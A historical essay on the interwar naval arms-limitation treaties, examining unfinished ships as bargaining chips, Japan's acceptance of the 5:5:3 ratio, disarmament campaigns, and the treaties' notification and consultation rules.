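If each power had finished only the ships it was already paying for, the United States would have been far ahead. But Buckley estimates that if all three had completed their full programmes, Britain would have been slightly ahead and Japan close behind. This estimate presumably includes ships that Britain and Japan had not yet begun. The American programme was therefore a strong threat only if its rivals ran out of money first. Compared with completing all three programmes, the treaty left the United States no worse off against Britain and cut Japan from 90 per cent of American strength to 60.

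Hughes presented Japan's 60 per cent ratio as a fact about the fleets of 1921. In the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he told his ambassador that the United States had not chosen a ratio for Japan but had used existing strength. He included partly built ships in that strength. According to a press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, a half-built ship counted as half a ship. Hughes wrote that by this method the true ratio was nearer 10 to 5 than 10 to 6, so the American offer was generous.

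Japan's strength relative to the United States depended heavily on which ships were counted. If only finished ships count, including the old ones on both sides, the figures in Hughes's own proposal put Japan at about 63 per cent of American tonnage. By counting unfinished hulls as well, the United States could use the money it had already spent on them to argue for a lower Japanese limit, whether or not Congress ever voted the funds to finish them.

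### Whether Congress would have paid

Harding spoke as though Congress would fund a naval race. In an off-the-record interview a month before the conference, he said that if the other powers refused to deal and wanted a race, the United States would "go to it", according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. But Buckley writes that people in his administration seriously doubted whether Congress would pay to finish the fifteen ships, let alone maintain them or build the smaller warships that would have to accompany them. Congress had already pushed Harding towards a conference, with strong public support.

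According to Buckley, the administration could instead have finished the ships and fortified the Pacific islands, finished the ships alone, stopped building without asking other countries to stop, or joined Britain and Japan in dividing Asia into spheres of influence. Congress would probably have rejected all of these except stopping alone, which would have left Britain and Japan free to build. If the United States was not going to finish the ships, it did better to give them up in exchange for limits on the British and Japanese navies than to abandon them for nothing.

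Hughes's offer also made the American threat more credible. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and sat on the American delegation, did not believe Britain or Japan would accept, but he thought a refusal would put the blame on them. Harding could then have gone back to Congress with a much better case for the ships. A foreign government that refused because it doubted the American threat might therefore have led Congress to vote for them.

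British ministers wanted to avoid a naval race with the United States. Austen Chamberlain, the finance minister, said there was little doubt that the United States would outstrip Britain (Maurer and Maurer, 2023, *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*). Prime Minister David Lloyd George feared that the United States might also demand harsher terms on Britain's war debts. His government had stopped building capital ships after the war in the hope that the Americans would do the same, but they had not. In the winter of 1920–21 it reluctantly decided to compete if negotiations failed, although the British economy was about to shrink by almost a tenth.

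The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz has argued that the Washington treaty may have been irrelevant, because domestic politics would have stopped the three navies anyway. Costlow (2022) similarly argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* that the treaty mostly ratified what the governments had already decided, and points to budget cuts in all three countries.

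In Goldstein and Maurer, John Maurer replies to Berkowitz that recent experience gave little reason to expect an agreement. Lloyd George failed to get one at the Paris peace conference in 1919, even though he threatened to withhold British support for the League of Nations, and a special mission to Washington later that year also failed. Maurer is surely right that the treaty was not inevitable, but his evidence bears less on whether Congress would have paid for the ships. Still, Berkowitz's argument requires more than a reluctant Congress, because the treaty was irrelevant only if all three governments would have stopped building without it. If only the Americans had stopped, Britain and Japan could have gained on them at much lower cost.

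### Katō Tomosaburō's case for 60 per cent

Katō, the navy minister who accepted the American ratio, was also the architect of the Japanese programme that it ended. His "eight-eight" plan called for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. The navy's budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, when it took almost a third of government spending. As early as February 1919, Katō told a committee of the Diet, the Japanese parliament, that Japan was not up to competing with the United States. Costlow quotes him as saying, when the American invitation arrived, that there was no chance of building the eight-eight fleet and that he wanted to scrap it when he could. The Japanese programme was thus a bargaining chip much like the American one, since each government offered to give up ships that some of its own leaders did not expect to see finished.

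Katō also thought that an inferior ratio could benefit the weaker side. He told colleagues that because Japan's national strength was so far below that of Britain and the United States, it would be to Japan's advantage "to keep them tied down" to 10:10:6. A fixed ratio restrains a rich country more than a poor one, because the rich country could otherwise build far beyond it. Without a treaty, only taxpayers' unwillingness to fund more ships would have kept the United States from exceeding five battleships for every three of Japan's.

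The delegation's chief naval expert, Katō Kanji, who was not related to the minister, drew the opposite conclusion from American wealth. As Sadao Asada explains in Goldstein and Maurer, Katō Kanji thought that American industry could turn out warships quickly once a war began, so the United States could make do with a modest peacetime fleet, while Japan needed a large one and an early decisive battle. He considered anything below 70 per cent unsafe and argued that a sovereign country was entitled to equality.

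Katō Kanji was right that limiting ships does not limit shipyards. But his argument does not show that Japan would have been safer without the treaty, since it would have faced the same American shipyards and probably a larger American fleet. The naval authorities in Tokyo recognized this. In a reply that Costlow quotes, they called a 70 per cent ratio mandatory but then agreed to accept less, because a breakdown in negotiations would lead to a more intense arms race that Japan could not win on numbers.

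Katō Tomosaburō still wanted the freeze on Pacific bases in return. According to the minutes quoted in *Memorandum of Conversation* by the American diplomat Robert Pell, Katō told Hughes and Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, that he did not know how to justify 60 per cent to the Japanese public. He said it would help if the United States agreed not to add to its fortifications and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Hughes refused to treat this as a separate favour and made it part of a settlement that included the ratio and the Four-Power Treaty. The freeze Katō obtained did not cover Hawaii.

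The United States probably gave up little by accepting the freeze, because Hughes did not expect Congress to pay for major bases in the western Pacific in peacetime. The freeze was worth a great deal to Japan, so it looks more like an ordinary trade in which each side gave up what it valued less than a Japanese ruse. An American critic, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), called the quarrel over the ratio "a cloud of dust" meant to hide Japan's real objective, but this overstates Japanese cunning. Katō Kanji fought his own minister over the ratio and wept when Japan gave way.

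### The dispute over the *Mutsu*

Hughes's list of ships for scrapping included the *Mutsu*, a Japanese battleship that he classed as launched but unfinished. Katō replied that the ship had been practically complete for months and had steamed 500 miles under its own power. It had gone into commission two days earlier and was about to join the fleet. He said that the Japanese public would resent its loss and that this would damage the good relations the treaty was supposed to create.

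The tonnage figures also supported Katō's case. The *Mutsu* displaced about 33,800 tons. Counting it with Japan's other finished ships, old and new, raised the Japanese fleet from about 63 to 68 per cent of the American one on the tonnages in Hughes's proposal. That was close to the ratio Japan's admirals had demanded. So if the *Mutsu* counted as finished and the unfinished American ships did not count, Hughes's principle of existing strength supported Japan almost as well as it supported the United States.

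Hughes, Katō and Balfour reached a settlement in mid-December. According to a report in Papers Past, Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped an older ship, while the ratio stayed the same. To preserve it, the United States finished the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia*, and Britain gained its two new battleships. Saving one Japanese ship put four more large warships into the British and American fleets. This is the main reason the United States gave up about 75,000 tons less than Hughes had first offered.

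The *Mutsu* was a poor bargaining chip because it was finished. Katō could expect little protest at home if he abandoned eight ships that Japan had not begun, and he could give up half-built hulls with some difficulty. But he thought scrapping a battleship in commission might lose him public consent to the whole agreement.

### Reading Japan's instructions

Codebreaking also gave American negotiators an advantage. Herbert Yardley, a former State Department code clerk, ran a secret office in New York that decoded foreign governments' telegrams. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, his staff decoded a message to Katō on 2 December 1921, four days after Tokyo sent it. It told him to avoid a clash with Britain and America, and allowed him to accept 5:5:3 if they pressed him. Yardley later compared this advantage to seeing an opponent's hidden card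 in stud poker.

In *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley*, Nedved (2023) calls the codebreaking at the conference the most celebrated achievement of Yardley's bureau. But its effect on the result is easy to exaggerate, and the Defense Department's historian warns that the story of Yardley's life may be only 80 per cent true. Hughes had already called the 60 per cent ratio essential in his November telegram to Tokyo. Katō more or less revealed his position in person when he asked Hughes and Balfour how he could defend 60 per cent at home. According to a report from Tokyo dated 3 December, also in Papers Past, the government had cabled Katō to accept the ratio and seek limits on American fortifications.

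The American ambassador learned much the same thing by asking. *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* reported that the foreign minister, Uchida, was prepared to yield on the ratio as part of a general agreement on the Pacific. Members of the Privy Council, which advised the emperor, understood that Japan would not insist on 70 per cent.

The decoded message may therefore have given Hughes a few days of extra confidence, which could have mattered if he would otherwise have offered a compromise of, say, 65 per cent. It cannot explain why Tokyo was willing to accept less than 70. In the made-up example above, a negotiator learns from the other side's instructions that it will go as low as 60, but it is willing to go that low because of the prospect of an expensive race.

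### Later programmes and later conferences

If unfinished ships bring about agreements, later conferences should have succeeded when the United States had a credible programme and failed when it did not. The record fits fairly well, although the 1919 talks are a clear exception.

| Negotiation | American programme at the time | What the United States could offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with Britain, 1919–20 | Sixteen capital ships, none finished | To stop or reduce the programme | No agreement |
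| Washington, 1921–22 | The same programme, with one ship finished | To scrap most of the other fifteen | Agreement at 5:5:3 |
| Geneva, 1927 | Eight heavy cruisers authorised, two begun | Very little | No agreement |
| London, 1930 | Fifteen more heavy cruisers authorised in 1929 | To drop five of the 23 and delay three | Agreement |
| London, 1935–36 | Authority to build up to the existing treaty limits | Nothing above those limits | Japan left |

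At Geneva in 1927 the Americans asked Britain for equality in cruisers but had very little to trade. Congress had authorised eight heavy cruisers (those with 8-inch guns) in 1924, but work had begun on only two. Britain and Australia between them had about a dozen built or under construction. The British had no pressing reason to give up the 70 or so cruisers of all kinds they said they needed to protect their trade routes. Relations between the two countries reached a low point after the conference failed, according to *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982).

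Congress responded in February 1929 with an act authorising 15 more heavy cruisers and an aircraft carrier. The act set dates for starting the cruisers, which made the programme more credible, and let the president suspend construction if a new naval agreement was signed. With the eight from 1924, this brought the American total to 23 heavy cruisers built, under construction or planned. At London the following year, the United States accepted 18. It also agreed to finish only 15 by 1935 and to space out the last three, so that for some years Japan's 108,400 tons would be about 72 per cent of the American 150,000. Britain reduced its requirement from 70 cruisers to 50.

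The cruiser act probably helped produce the agreement, but both governments had also changed. Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929 and Ramsay MacDonald became prime minister in June, and both wanted an agreement. That July MacDonald suspended work on two cruisers and Hoover delayed three. The new programme and the new leaders arrived within a few months of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

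The Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934 did not persuade Japan to stay in the treaty system. It authorised the president to build the navy up to the limits of the 1922 and 1930 treaties. The American fleet was well below those limits, so this was a large programme, but it was a weak bargaining chip. The United States had no planned ships above the limits that it could offer to give up. The act also did not threaten Japan with a bigger American fleet if the treaties ended, since it authorised only the tonnage they already allowed. Congress had to vote the money separately, and in 1936 American plans still did not aim to reach full treaty strength until 1942.

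The act also came too late to have shaped Japan's first objections. *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* reports a speech that Foreign Minister Hirota made to the Diet about two months before the act became law. Hirota said that Japan had not yet decided its policy for the next conference, but he doubted that limiting navies by ratio was rational. A larger American programme might have changed some minds in Tokyo, but ships are less useful for bargaining with a government that objects to the principle of an inferior ratio than with one that, like Katō's in 1921, only wants a better figure.

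Bargaining chips can also encourage the building they are supposed to prevent. Asada describes how the Japanese navy, studying the lessons of Washington, expected another conference on smaller warships. Its planners thought Japan would do best if the conference coincided with the completion of its building plan in 1928, and the Naval General Staff asked to speed that plan up. This was a sensible response to Hughes's method, because every navy has a reason to start building before a conference if negotiators base limits on existing strength and count partly built ships.

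### What power decided and what it left open

Maurer and Maurer conclude from the events of 1921 that major breakthroughs in arms control have depended on rivals fearing American power. Their argument convincingly explains who made the larger concessions. Britain gave up the naval supremacy it had held for a century, and Japan accepted less than its navy thought safe, because both expected to lose a naval race. It also explains why the Americans did badly at Geneva, when they had little to give up.

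The realist explanation accounts less well for the timing. In 1919 the United States was already richer than Britain and had the same programme under way, yet the two governments could not agree. Realists can reply that the recession of 1921 changed what each could afford, which is probably part of the answer. But the terms also changed. Wilson had tied the fleet to his plans for the League, and Lloyd George had wanted an agreement that preserved British supremacy. Hughes proposed equality, named the ships to be scrapped, offered to have the United States make the largest cut, and dealt with the Anglo-Japanese alliance and the Pacific bases at the same conference. Hall argues that the naval treaties allowed Britain to cede supremacy gracefully by calling the result parity. Someone had to devise such terms before fear of an arms race could produce a treaty, which supports the institutionalist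 view that rules help governments settle on one bargain among several.

The treaty also lasted longer than the threat behind it. The 5:5:3 ratio reflected what British and Japanese leaders in 1921 thought the United States might build, and it kept limiting Japan's capital ships during years when Congress funded very few warships of any kind. Japan stayed in the treaty for more than a decade, although if treaties merely reflected the current balance of power, it should have asked for better terms or left as soon as the American threat looked empty. But once the United States had scrapped its unfinished battleships, it could not trade them again, and by the 1930s Japan's naval leaders had come to doubt that Americans would ever pay to replace them.

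## Public campaigns for disarmament

Between the failed talks of 1919 and the Washington conference, American politics changed much more than the American building programme. From December 1920, church congregations, women's organisations, newspapers and a rebellious senator pressed the government to seek naval limits. This suggests a third explanation of the treaties, that ideas and organised opinion produced them. The campaign clearly had some effect, because a president who wanted a bigger navy ended up calling the conference. But he may have been using the campaigners as much as giving way to them. In Japan, a similar campaign lost heavily in parliament, yet the government agreed to negotiate a few months later.

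### Borah's resolution

William Borah, a Republican senator from Idaho, had helped keep the United States out of the League of Nations. Wilson had argued that a country outside the League would need a huge navy, and Borah wanted to prove him wrong. In December 1920 he proposed that the president invite Britain and Japan to a conference on cutting naval spending and construction. *Practical Disarmament* (1920), an editorial in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, explained that this might work where the League's efforts had not because it would include the United States. Japan had endorsed disarmament at the League but refused to be bound while the United States, a non-member, proposed to double its naval appropriations.

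In January, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved an amended version that called for reductions over the next five years, according to the Evening Post's *Reduction of Programmes* (1921). Senator Reed Smoot blocked a vote in February. A report in Utah Digital Newspapers describes a rival proposal to work through the League's disarmament commission. Borah replied that nothing could yet be done about general disarmament, but that naval limits were achievable.

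Harding, who took office in March, had called for "a big navy and a big merchant marine" the previous December. At first his allies in Congress held Borah off. In late April the House of Representatives rejected every disarmament proposal and then passed the $396 million naval bill by 217 votes to 15. The Evening Post's *U.S. Appropriations* (1921) reports that the Republican leader, Frank Mondell, told members to wait until nobody could misunderstand American motives, and indicated that he spoke for Harding. On 4 May the Senate Naval Committee also followed Harding's wishes and turned Borah down, according to a history blog, JFK+50's *President Will Not Be Embarrassed by the House* (2021).

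Before the end of the month, the full Senate unanimously passed Borah's proposal as an amendment to the naval bill. Hansard (1921), the record of the British parliament, shows that Lloyd George received the news cautiously. When a member asked him on 30 May whether Britain would now stop building new warships, he said that everything depended on whether the Americans acted on the amendment. He also agreed with another member that it did not cover ships already under construction, which Hughes would offer to scrap that November.

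House Republicans tried to replace the amendment with a resolution supporting Harding's declared plan for a conference. Harding then gave way on the wording. He wrote to Mondell that he was "vastly more concerned" about a favourable attitude in Congress than about the form it took, and the House adopted Borah's text by 330 votes to 4, according to the Auckland Star's *Armaments Limitation* (1921). On 8 July the State Department asked Britain, France, Italy and Japan whether they would attend a conference.

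The House changed its position in about two months, while the recession continued and the membership stayed almost the same. Harding's consent probably explains much of the change, so the 330 votes are weak evidence of what members believed. The Senate vote is better evidence that the campaign mattered, because senators unanimously backed a proposal that one of their own committees had just rejected on the president's behalf. But the vote committed senators to little, since the amendment asked the president to invite two governments to talk and did not cancel any ships.

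### Petitions and the advisory committee

The Women's Committee for World Disarmament started work in March 1921, the month Harding took office. According to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Women's Committee for World Disarmament Collected Records*, its organisers wanted to use the public's political power to press the president and Congress for a disarmament conference and lower military spending. Richard Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994) lists several other groups that promoted the conference, including the Women's Peace Society and the Federal Council of Churches.

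Local congregations also wrote to Congress. The Congressional Record's *Proceedings and Debates of the Sixty-Seventh Congress* (1921) includes a resolution from St Paul's Church in Macon, Georgia, asking for a conference of the five great powers. Quakers petitioned the House, and the Record prints their request under 8 July, the day the State Department sent its inquiry. The same page has a petition for recognition of an Irish republic and a motorists' protest against a tariff on oil. Congress received petitions on many subjects, so a petition alone is weak evidence of influence.

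Business leaders also supported limits, mostly because they hoped for lower taxes. Even steel executives such as Charles Schwab approved, although their industry stood to lose warship orders. Fanning cites a British observer who thought it natural for Americans to admire naval limits because these offered them financial relief, moral satisfaction or both.

Hughes carefully managed this enthusiasm. At the suggestion of Elihu Root, a former secretary of state, he had Harding appoint an advisory committee to represent public opinion at the conference. It included politicians, defence officials, four women and the trade union leader Samuel Gompers, but no pacifists and few members of peace groups. Fanning concludes that the committee shielded Hughes from direct criticism and kept independent peace groups from interfering. Two of the excluded organisations later complained that it had rejected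 contrary views.

The publicity also helped Hughes against the admirals on his own side. He made his opening offer before members of Congress, journalists and a cheering gallery. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, the historian Ernest May writes that the offer and its instant popularity left the admirals at the conference powerless.

### Lynch, Dingman and the budget

In *Beyond Appeasement* (2007, first published in 1999), the political scientist Cecelia Lynch defends the interwar peace movements against the common charges that they were naive and ineffective and that they seriously weakened national efforts to resist Nazi Germany. Lynch argues that campaigners changed which policies people regarded as legitimate. If voters come to expect a government to seek an agreement before building more battleships, it can still build without negotiating, but it has to explain why. Campaigners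 can therefore matter even if no minister takes their advice.

Roger Dingman's *Power in the Pacific* (1976) puts the leaders' own interests first. Dingman argues that politicians in all three capitals took up arms limitation for domestic political ends, and the details in Fanning's history fit this well:

- Harding wanted an issue that would strengthen his position among Republicans. The treaties united the party behind him and kept Borah from leading it on disarmament.
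- Lloyd George had a coalition to hold together and welfare reforms to pay for. Fanning finds no strong public desire for disarmament in Britain, where the largest peace group, the League of Nations Union, concentrated on the League.
- Hara Takashi, the Japanese prime minister until an assassin killed him a week before the conference opened, hoped to win over the admirals and use their support to reduce the army's influence on foreign policy.

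The campaign Lloyd George faced was about money. The press owners Lord Northcliffe and Lord Rothermere attacked spending on battleships, which Rothermere called "squandermania". According to The National Interest, Lloyd George offered to make Rothermere the navy's civilian head. When Rothermere declined, Lloyd George appointed Lord Lee and told him to cut spending whatever the admirals said.

This points to the simplest explanation, that governments limited their navies because they could not afford them. Costlow combines this explanation with the first, describing a Congress that wanted both to balance the budget and to placate powerful peace organisations. The three explanations overlap but lead to different expectations.

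| Evidence | Changed legitimacy (Lynch) | Domestic advantage (Dingman) | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Campaigns grow before leaders move | Leaders move when a rival threatens them or a coalition needs holding together | Leaders move when money runs short |
| Private papers | Leaders rule out policies they want because the public would not accept them | Leaders discuss rivals, parties and credit | Leaders discuss costs |
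| Strong opinion but no treaty | Failure is embarrassing, and governments try again | Some leader would have lost support at home by agreeing | The treaty would have saved too little |

The timing suggests that budget pressure is not a complete explanation. The recession was well under way in April 1921, when the House passed the naval bill without calling for a conference. The Japanese Diet had passed a budget in March that gave half the national revenue to armaments, without a recorded vote, according to the Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921). Budget pressure also cannot explain why a government would want a treaty instead of just building less, unless it worries about what its rivals will do.

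Harding's private remarks give some support to both Lynch and Dingman. After dining with him, Lodge recorded that the president felt "very strongly about having our six battle cruisers built", but also saw a great need to make an offer that would satisfy "the desires of the country". Harding would have preferred to build the ships, but public opinion constrained him. He also stood to gain at home if the other powers refused his offer. Lynch seems to explain better why Harding had to make the offer, and Dingman how he intended to benefit from it. The record does not show how much the country's desires had to do with peace, since voters who only wanted lower taxes would have put Harding in much the same position.

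Nobody ran scientific opinion polls in these years, so historians have to judge the strength of public opinion from petitions, editorials and votes. Campaigners produced much of this material to look strong. Fanning deals with this problem by comparing conferences, and the most useful comparison is with Geneva.

### Geneva in 1927 and London in 1930

By the mid-1920s, further limits had plenty of public support. Fanning writes that Calvin Coolidge, who succeeded Harding in 1923, joined the League's preparatory talks on disarmament partly because the public seemed to favour it. Interest in another conference also grew in Japan, where people worried about British plans to fortify Singapore. The Geneva conference failed anyway, so public support was evidently not enough to produce a treaty.

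A desire to save money was not enough either. Coolidge was paying down the national debt, and in Britain Winston Churchill, then finance minister, had opposed building more cruisers because they would compete with welfare reform for money. Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister, had nonetheless sided with the Admiralty two years before Geneva. He guessed that Churchill would stay if overruled but that the navy's civilian head, William Bridgeman, would resign. This supports Dingman, since the need to keep a cabinet together could push a leader towards the admirals just as easily as towards a treaty. It also shows a weakness in Dingman's account, because politicians nearly always have some domestic reason for what they do, and a historian who looks for one will usually find it.

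Supporters of a larger navy had learned to campaign too. William Shearer, a lobbyist with friends among naval officers, told Congress and newspaper readers that Britain had a four-to-one advantage in cruisers. The head of the Navy League established an annual Navy Day on Theodore Roosevelt's birthday, with ships, bands and fireworks. Disarmament activists, according to a review in Connections of a history of the interwar campaigns, had trouble when publics in different countries wanted incompatible things. The cruiser dispute at Geneva was one such case, since Americans and Britons could both sincerely want disarmament on their own country's terms.

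Lynch's argument fits later events better. In August 1928 the United States, Britain, Japan and twelve other states signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact, renouncing war as an instrument of national policy. American peace groups had campaigned hard for it. One of their leaders, Carrie Chapman Catt, had led the campaign for women's suffrage and now ran a coalition of women's organisations. An essay published by SHGAPE, a society of historians, describes the coalition as moderate and more concerned with educating the public than with passing laws. When Hoover and MacDonald met in October 1929 to prepare for the London conference, they issued a joint statement that treated the pact as a positive obligation to guide national policy. Even the cruiser act of February 1929 allowed for a new treaty. In both cases politicians acted as though they had to justify building warships instead of seeking a treaty,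 as Lynch would expect.

But the same act gave the United States something to trade, so London is not a clear test of the campaigns' influence. MacDonald also does not seem to have been under the peace lobby's control. Fanning says he was on poor terms with the League of Nations Union, which never became politically powerful. MacDonald wanted an agreement for his own reasons, and the campaigners probably made it easier for him to pursue one.

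If treaty limits did become the expected way to handle naval rivalry, that expectation faded quickly. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, when Japan walked out of the last conference in January 1936, the *Washington Post* found "no cause for excitement". American leaders were confident of winning any arms race that followed.

### Ozaki Yukio's campaign in Japan

Ozaki Yukio, a former minister, led the best-known disarmament campaign in Japan. His party, the Kenseikai, which was the main opposition, expelled him in early February 1921. The immediate reason was that he had not supported its bill on voting rights. The Waikato Times' *Japanese Politics* (1921) reported a belief in Tokyo that disarmament was the real reason, and that 27 members had resigned in sympathy. Kawasaki, in *普通選挙運動における「独立の生計」*, a study of the suffrage movement, instead traces the split to the party's insistence that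 voters should have an independent livelihood. Kawasaki's explanation seems safer because the party had already been fighting over suffrage for more than a year.

A few days later Ozaki asked the Diet to support a naval agreement with Britain and the United States, along with cuts to the army in line with the League's proposals. The government's supporters and the opposition joined to defeat him. The Hawera & Normanby Star's *Disarmament* (1921) gives the vote as 245 to 33, while a second cable in the same newspaper, *Naval Disarmament* (1921), gives it as 225 to 38. He therefore won 12 to 14 per cent of the vote. His opponents said they approved of disarmament in principle but that Japan could not take the lead.

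This crushing defeat does not show that Japanese politicians were uniquely hostile to the idea. The American House also rejected disarmament proposals that spring, when the president opposed them, and approved one overwhelmingly when he changed his mind. Members of the Diet may likewise have been following their leaders. Ozaki kept campaigning and published a book on arms limitation, *軍備制限論* (1921). Fanning credits his speeches and articles with persuading more politicians to call for talks with Washington.

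Even so, Ozaki probably affected the result much less than Borah did. Hara had his own reasons for taking part in the Washington conference, including fear that Britain and the United States would settle matters without Japan. The organised peace movement was also small and close to the government. One of its two largest groups, the League of Nations Association of Japan, relied on business donations and official subsidies, including 100,000 yen from the Foreign Ministry in 1924–25. It lobbied for the Washington treaties in 1922, but it could hardly have forced a reluctant government to sign them.

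### Open and closed societies

Realists can accept that peace campaigns were powerful and still regard them as dangerous. Voters and legislators can stop an open society from building warships, but a closed society's rulers can ignore or suppress such pressure. A treaty that depends on public opinion would then restrain only one side. May reports that during the Cold War, political scientists drew a similar warning from the Washington conference and advised against agreements that assumed public opinion would constrain the Soviet side in anything like the same way.

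Japan in the 1920s does not fit the description of a closed society very well. It had competing parties, influential newspapers and a parliament that voted on the budget, and party politicians led its governments for most of the decade. Koike's *ワシントン海軍軍縮会議前後の海軍部内状況*, a study of the Japanese navy around the time of the Washington conference, cites the view that unelected institutions had grown weaker, and that the navy's dominant group accepted party government and pursued its interests within it. As finance minister, Hamaguchi Osachi overcame opposition from naval officials to cut 50 million yen from the navy's 1925 estimates, although the cruiser programme survived.

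Hamaguchi became prime minister in 1929 with a policy of conciliation abroad and thrift at home. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* describes the London treaty as essential to both. By April 1930 opponents were holding public protests against the treaty, and that November a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died the following year. Public opinion therefore put strong pressure on Japanese politicians, but much of that pressure was against naval limits.

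The realist argument is more persuasive on the question of who controlled the armed forces. Japan's constitution allowed military leaders to appeal directly to the emperor, which weakened the prime minister and the Diet against them. An American president who gave in to Borah could order the navy to comply, but a Japanese prime minister whom Ozaki convinced would still have had to win over the admirals. Campaigners could influence Japanese policy only while party politicians had enough authority over the navy to enforce it.

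## How the treaties shared information and reassured rivals

A politician who refused the admirals a new battleship had to believe that other governments were refusing their admirals too. The naval treaties provided no inspectors or permanent office. Each government relied on what the others declared, what its attachés and spies could find out, and promises to talk before acting. The institutionalist account holds only if these arrangements made a difference. If they did not, it is enough to say, as Gray does, that the 1920s were calm because the powers had little to fight about.

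### Notice of new ships

The 1922 treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, requires each power to tell the others "promptly" which capital ships and aircraft carriers it will replace, and the dates on which its government authorises each new ship and work on the keel begins. Each power must also give the new ship's standard displacement, length, beam (width) and mean draught (the average depth of the hull below the waterline), and report these figures again when the ship is completed.

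For most of the decade, the signatories had little to report about battleships because the building holiday allowed almost no new ones. The holiday itself probably reassured rivals more than the notices did. Apart from the treaty's few exceptions, any new battleship was a breach whatever its size, so a foreign attaché could recognize a violation without measuring the ship.

Navies were mostly building cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and the treaties did not require them to notify each other about these ships until 1930. The table compares the 1922 rules with those of the two London treaties, whose texts NavWeaps reproduces.

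| | 1922 | 1930 | 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships covered | Capital ships and aircraft carriers | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines | All of these types |
| When notice was due | "Promptly" | Within a month of laying the keel, and again within a month of completion | Yearly programme by the end of April; details at least four months before laying the keel |
| Details | Displacement, length, beam, draught | The same, with the ship's type and largest gun | The same, with speed, engine power, fuel, number of guns, torpedo tubes and aircraft |

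Under the 1930 rules, a navy might learn of a rival's cruiser a month after work had begun. It could still build a ship in response, since large warships took years to finish, but it had no chance to dissuade the rival from starting the first one. The 1936 rules required the builder to give at least four months' notice before starting work, and an important change to the design restarted the waiting period. Other navies could use that time to object or to adjust their own plans.

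Declarations give spies something to compare with what they see, although declarations alone cannot expose a government that leaves a ship out. Once a treaty requires notice, an undeclared hull in a shipyard is a breach even if the ship would have been within the limits. The longer list of 1936 also let a naval architect judge whether a ship with the declared guns and speed could plausibly weigh what its owner said. This check was incomplete because the list left out armour, one of the heaviest parts of a battleship.

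The 1936 treaty text on NavWeaps also required the parties to keep this information confidential until the country building the ship published it, so a government could inform foreign navies about a ship before informing its own public.

Some governments valued the information itself. In 1931, Turkey and the Soviet Union promised each other six months' notice of new warships, a year after a similar Greek–Turkish agreement. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study traces British interest in the 1935 agreement with Germany to the Admiralty, which wanted concrete information about German warship building as well as a limit on it.

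### Scrapping and replacement on a timetable

A power that destroys its ships first is exposed if the others delay. The 1922 treaty reduced this risk by setting the same deadlines for everyone. It came into force on 17 August 1923, and the United States, Britain and Japan then had six months to make their surplus capital ships unfit for war and eighteen months to finish disposing of them.

Under the treaty, a government disposing of a ship had six months to remove or destroy the guns, the revolving parts of the turrets, the fire-control instruments, the ammunition, the torpedo tubes and the wireless sets, along with either the main engines or the conning tower and side armour. It then had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target, and it could keep only one target ship at a time. A foreign observer could see from a distance that a battleship had lost its turrets. Because the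 first stage was quick and visible, each government could check that the others were disarming their ships before it had finished destroying its own.

Replacement followed a similar plan. A navy could normally replace a capital ship twenty years after its completion and start building the new one after seventeen. It had to begin disarming the old ship when the new one was ready, or within four years of laying the new keel if the new ship was late, so it could not keep both by building slowly. The treaty's tables set out these replacements for each power, so a planner in Tokyo could look up how many capital ships the United States would be allowed in a given year instead of guessing at the largest fleet American shipyards could produce.

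### Promises to consult

Under the Four-Power Treaty, the four powers would hold a conference on any dispute over the Pacific islands that diplomacy could not settle. If an outsider threatened the islands, the powers would "communicate with one another fully and frankly" about what to do, according to the text in Papers Past. An official report of 1922 in the National Library of New Zealand describes this consultation as the treaty's essential purpose.

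The treaty did not commit any of its parties to fight. The Harvard Crimson's *Maltreating the Treaty* pointed out that once the parties had communicated, they could do as they liked. The newspaper still defended the treaty, arguing that all four powers could feel their islands were safer and that ending the Anglo-Japanese alliance would remove a source of ill-feeling and suspicion.

The end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance probably mattered more to American planners than the promise to talk. On the treaty's 1922 lists, Britain and Japan together had 881,770 tons of capital ships, about 76 per cent more than the United States. Even if Britain would never have joined Japan in a war against the Americans, a cautious planner had reason to count the two fleets together while the alliance lasted.

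The consultation clause also covered very little territory. In the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Series No. 670* (1922), the four governments agreed that for Japan the clause applied only to southern Sakhalin, Formosa, the Pescadores and the islands Japan held under mandate, so it did not require them to consult over Manchuria in 1931.

The Five-Power Treaty had a broader clause, which let a power require the others to meet and reconsider the limits if it thought "any change of circumstances" had materially affected its naval security. It would learn what the others were prepared to concede, but it could not exceed its limits unless they all agreed. A power at war could suspend most of its obligations. In peacetime, if the others refused to amend the treaty, a worried government had to accept the limits or give two years' notice of ending them.

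The escalator clause of the 1930 London Naval Treaty let Britain, the United States or Japan exceed its tonnage limits in response to an outsider's naval construction, without the others' consent. The government had to state the size of the increase and the reasons for it, so the other two could distinguish a response to France or Italy from the start of an arms race against them.

Suppose Britain had answered new Italian destroyers by raising its 150,000-ton destroyer limit by a tenth. The United States and Japan could then have raised their limits in proportion, by 15,000 and 10,550 tons. The clause let Britain protect its security in the Mediterranean without leaving the treaty, but it risked spreading a European rivalry to the Pacific.

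The 1936 treaty slowed departures from its limits. A party that wanted to exceed them in response to a non-party's oversized ship had to give notice, consult the other parties and normally wait three months. The parties used this procedure in 1938. A party could also change its yearly building programme if circumstances changed, but not because another party was building within the limits.

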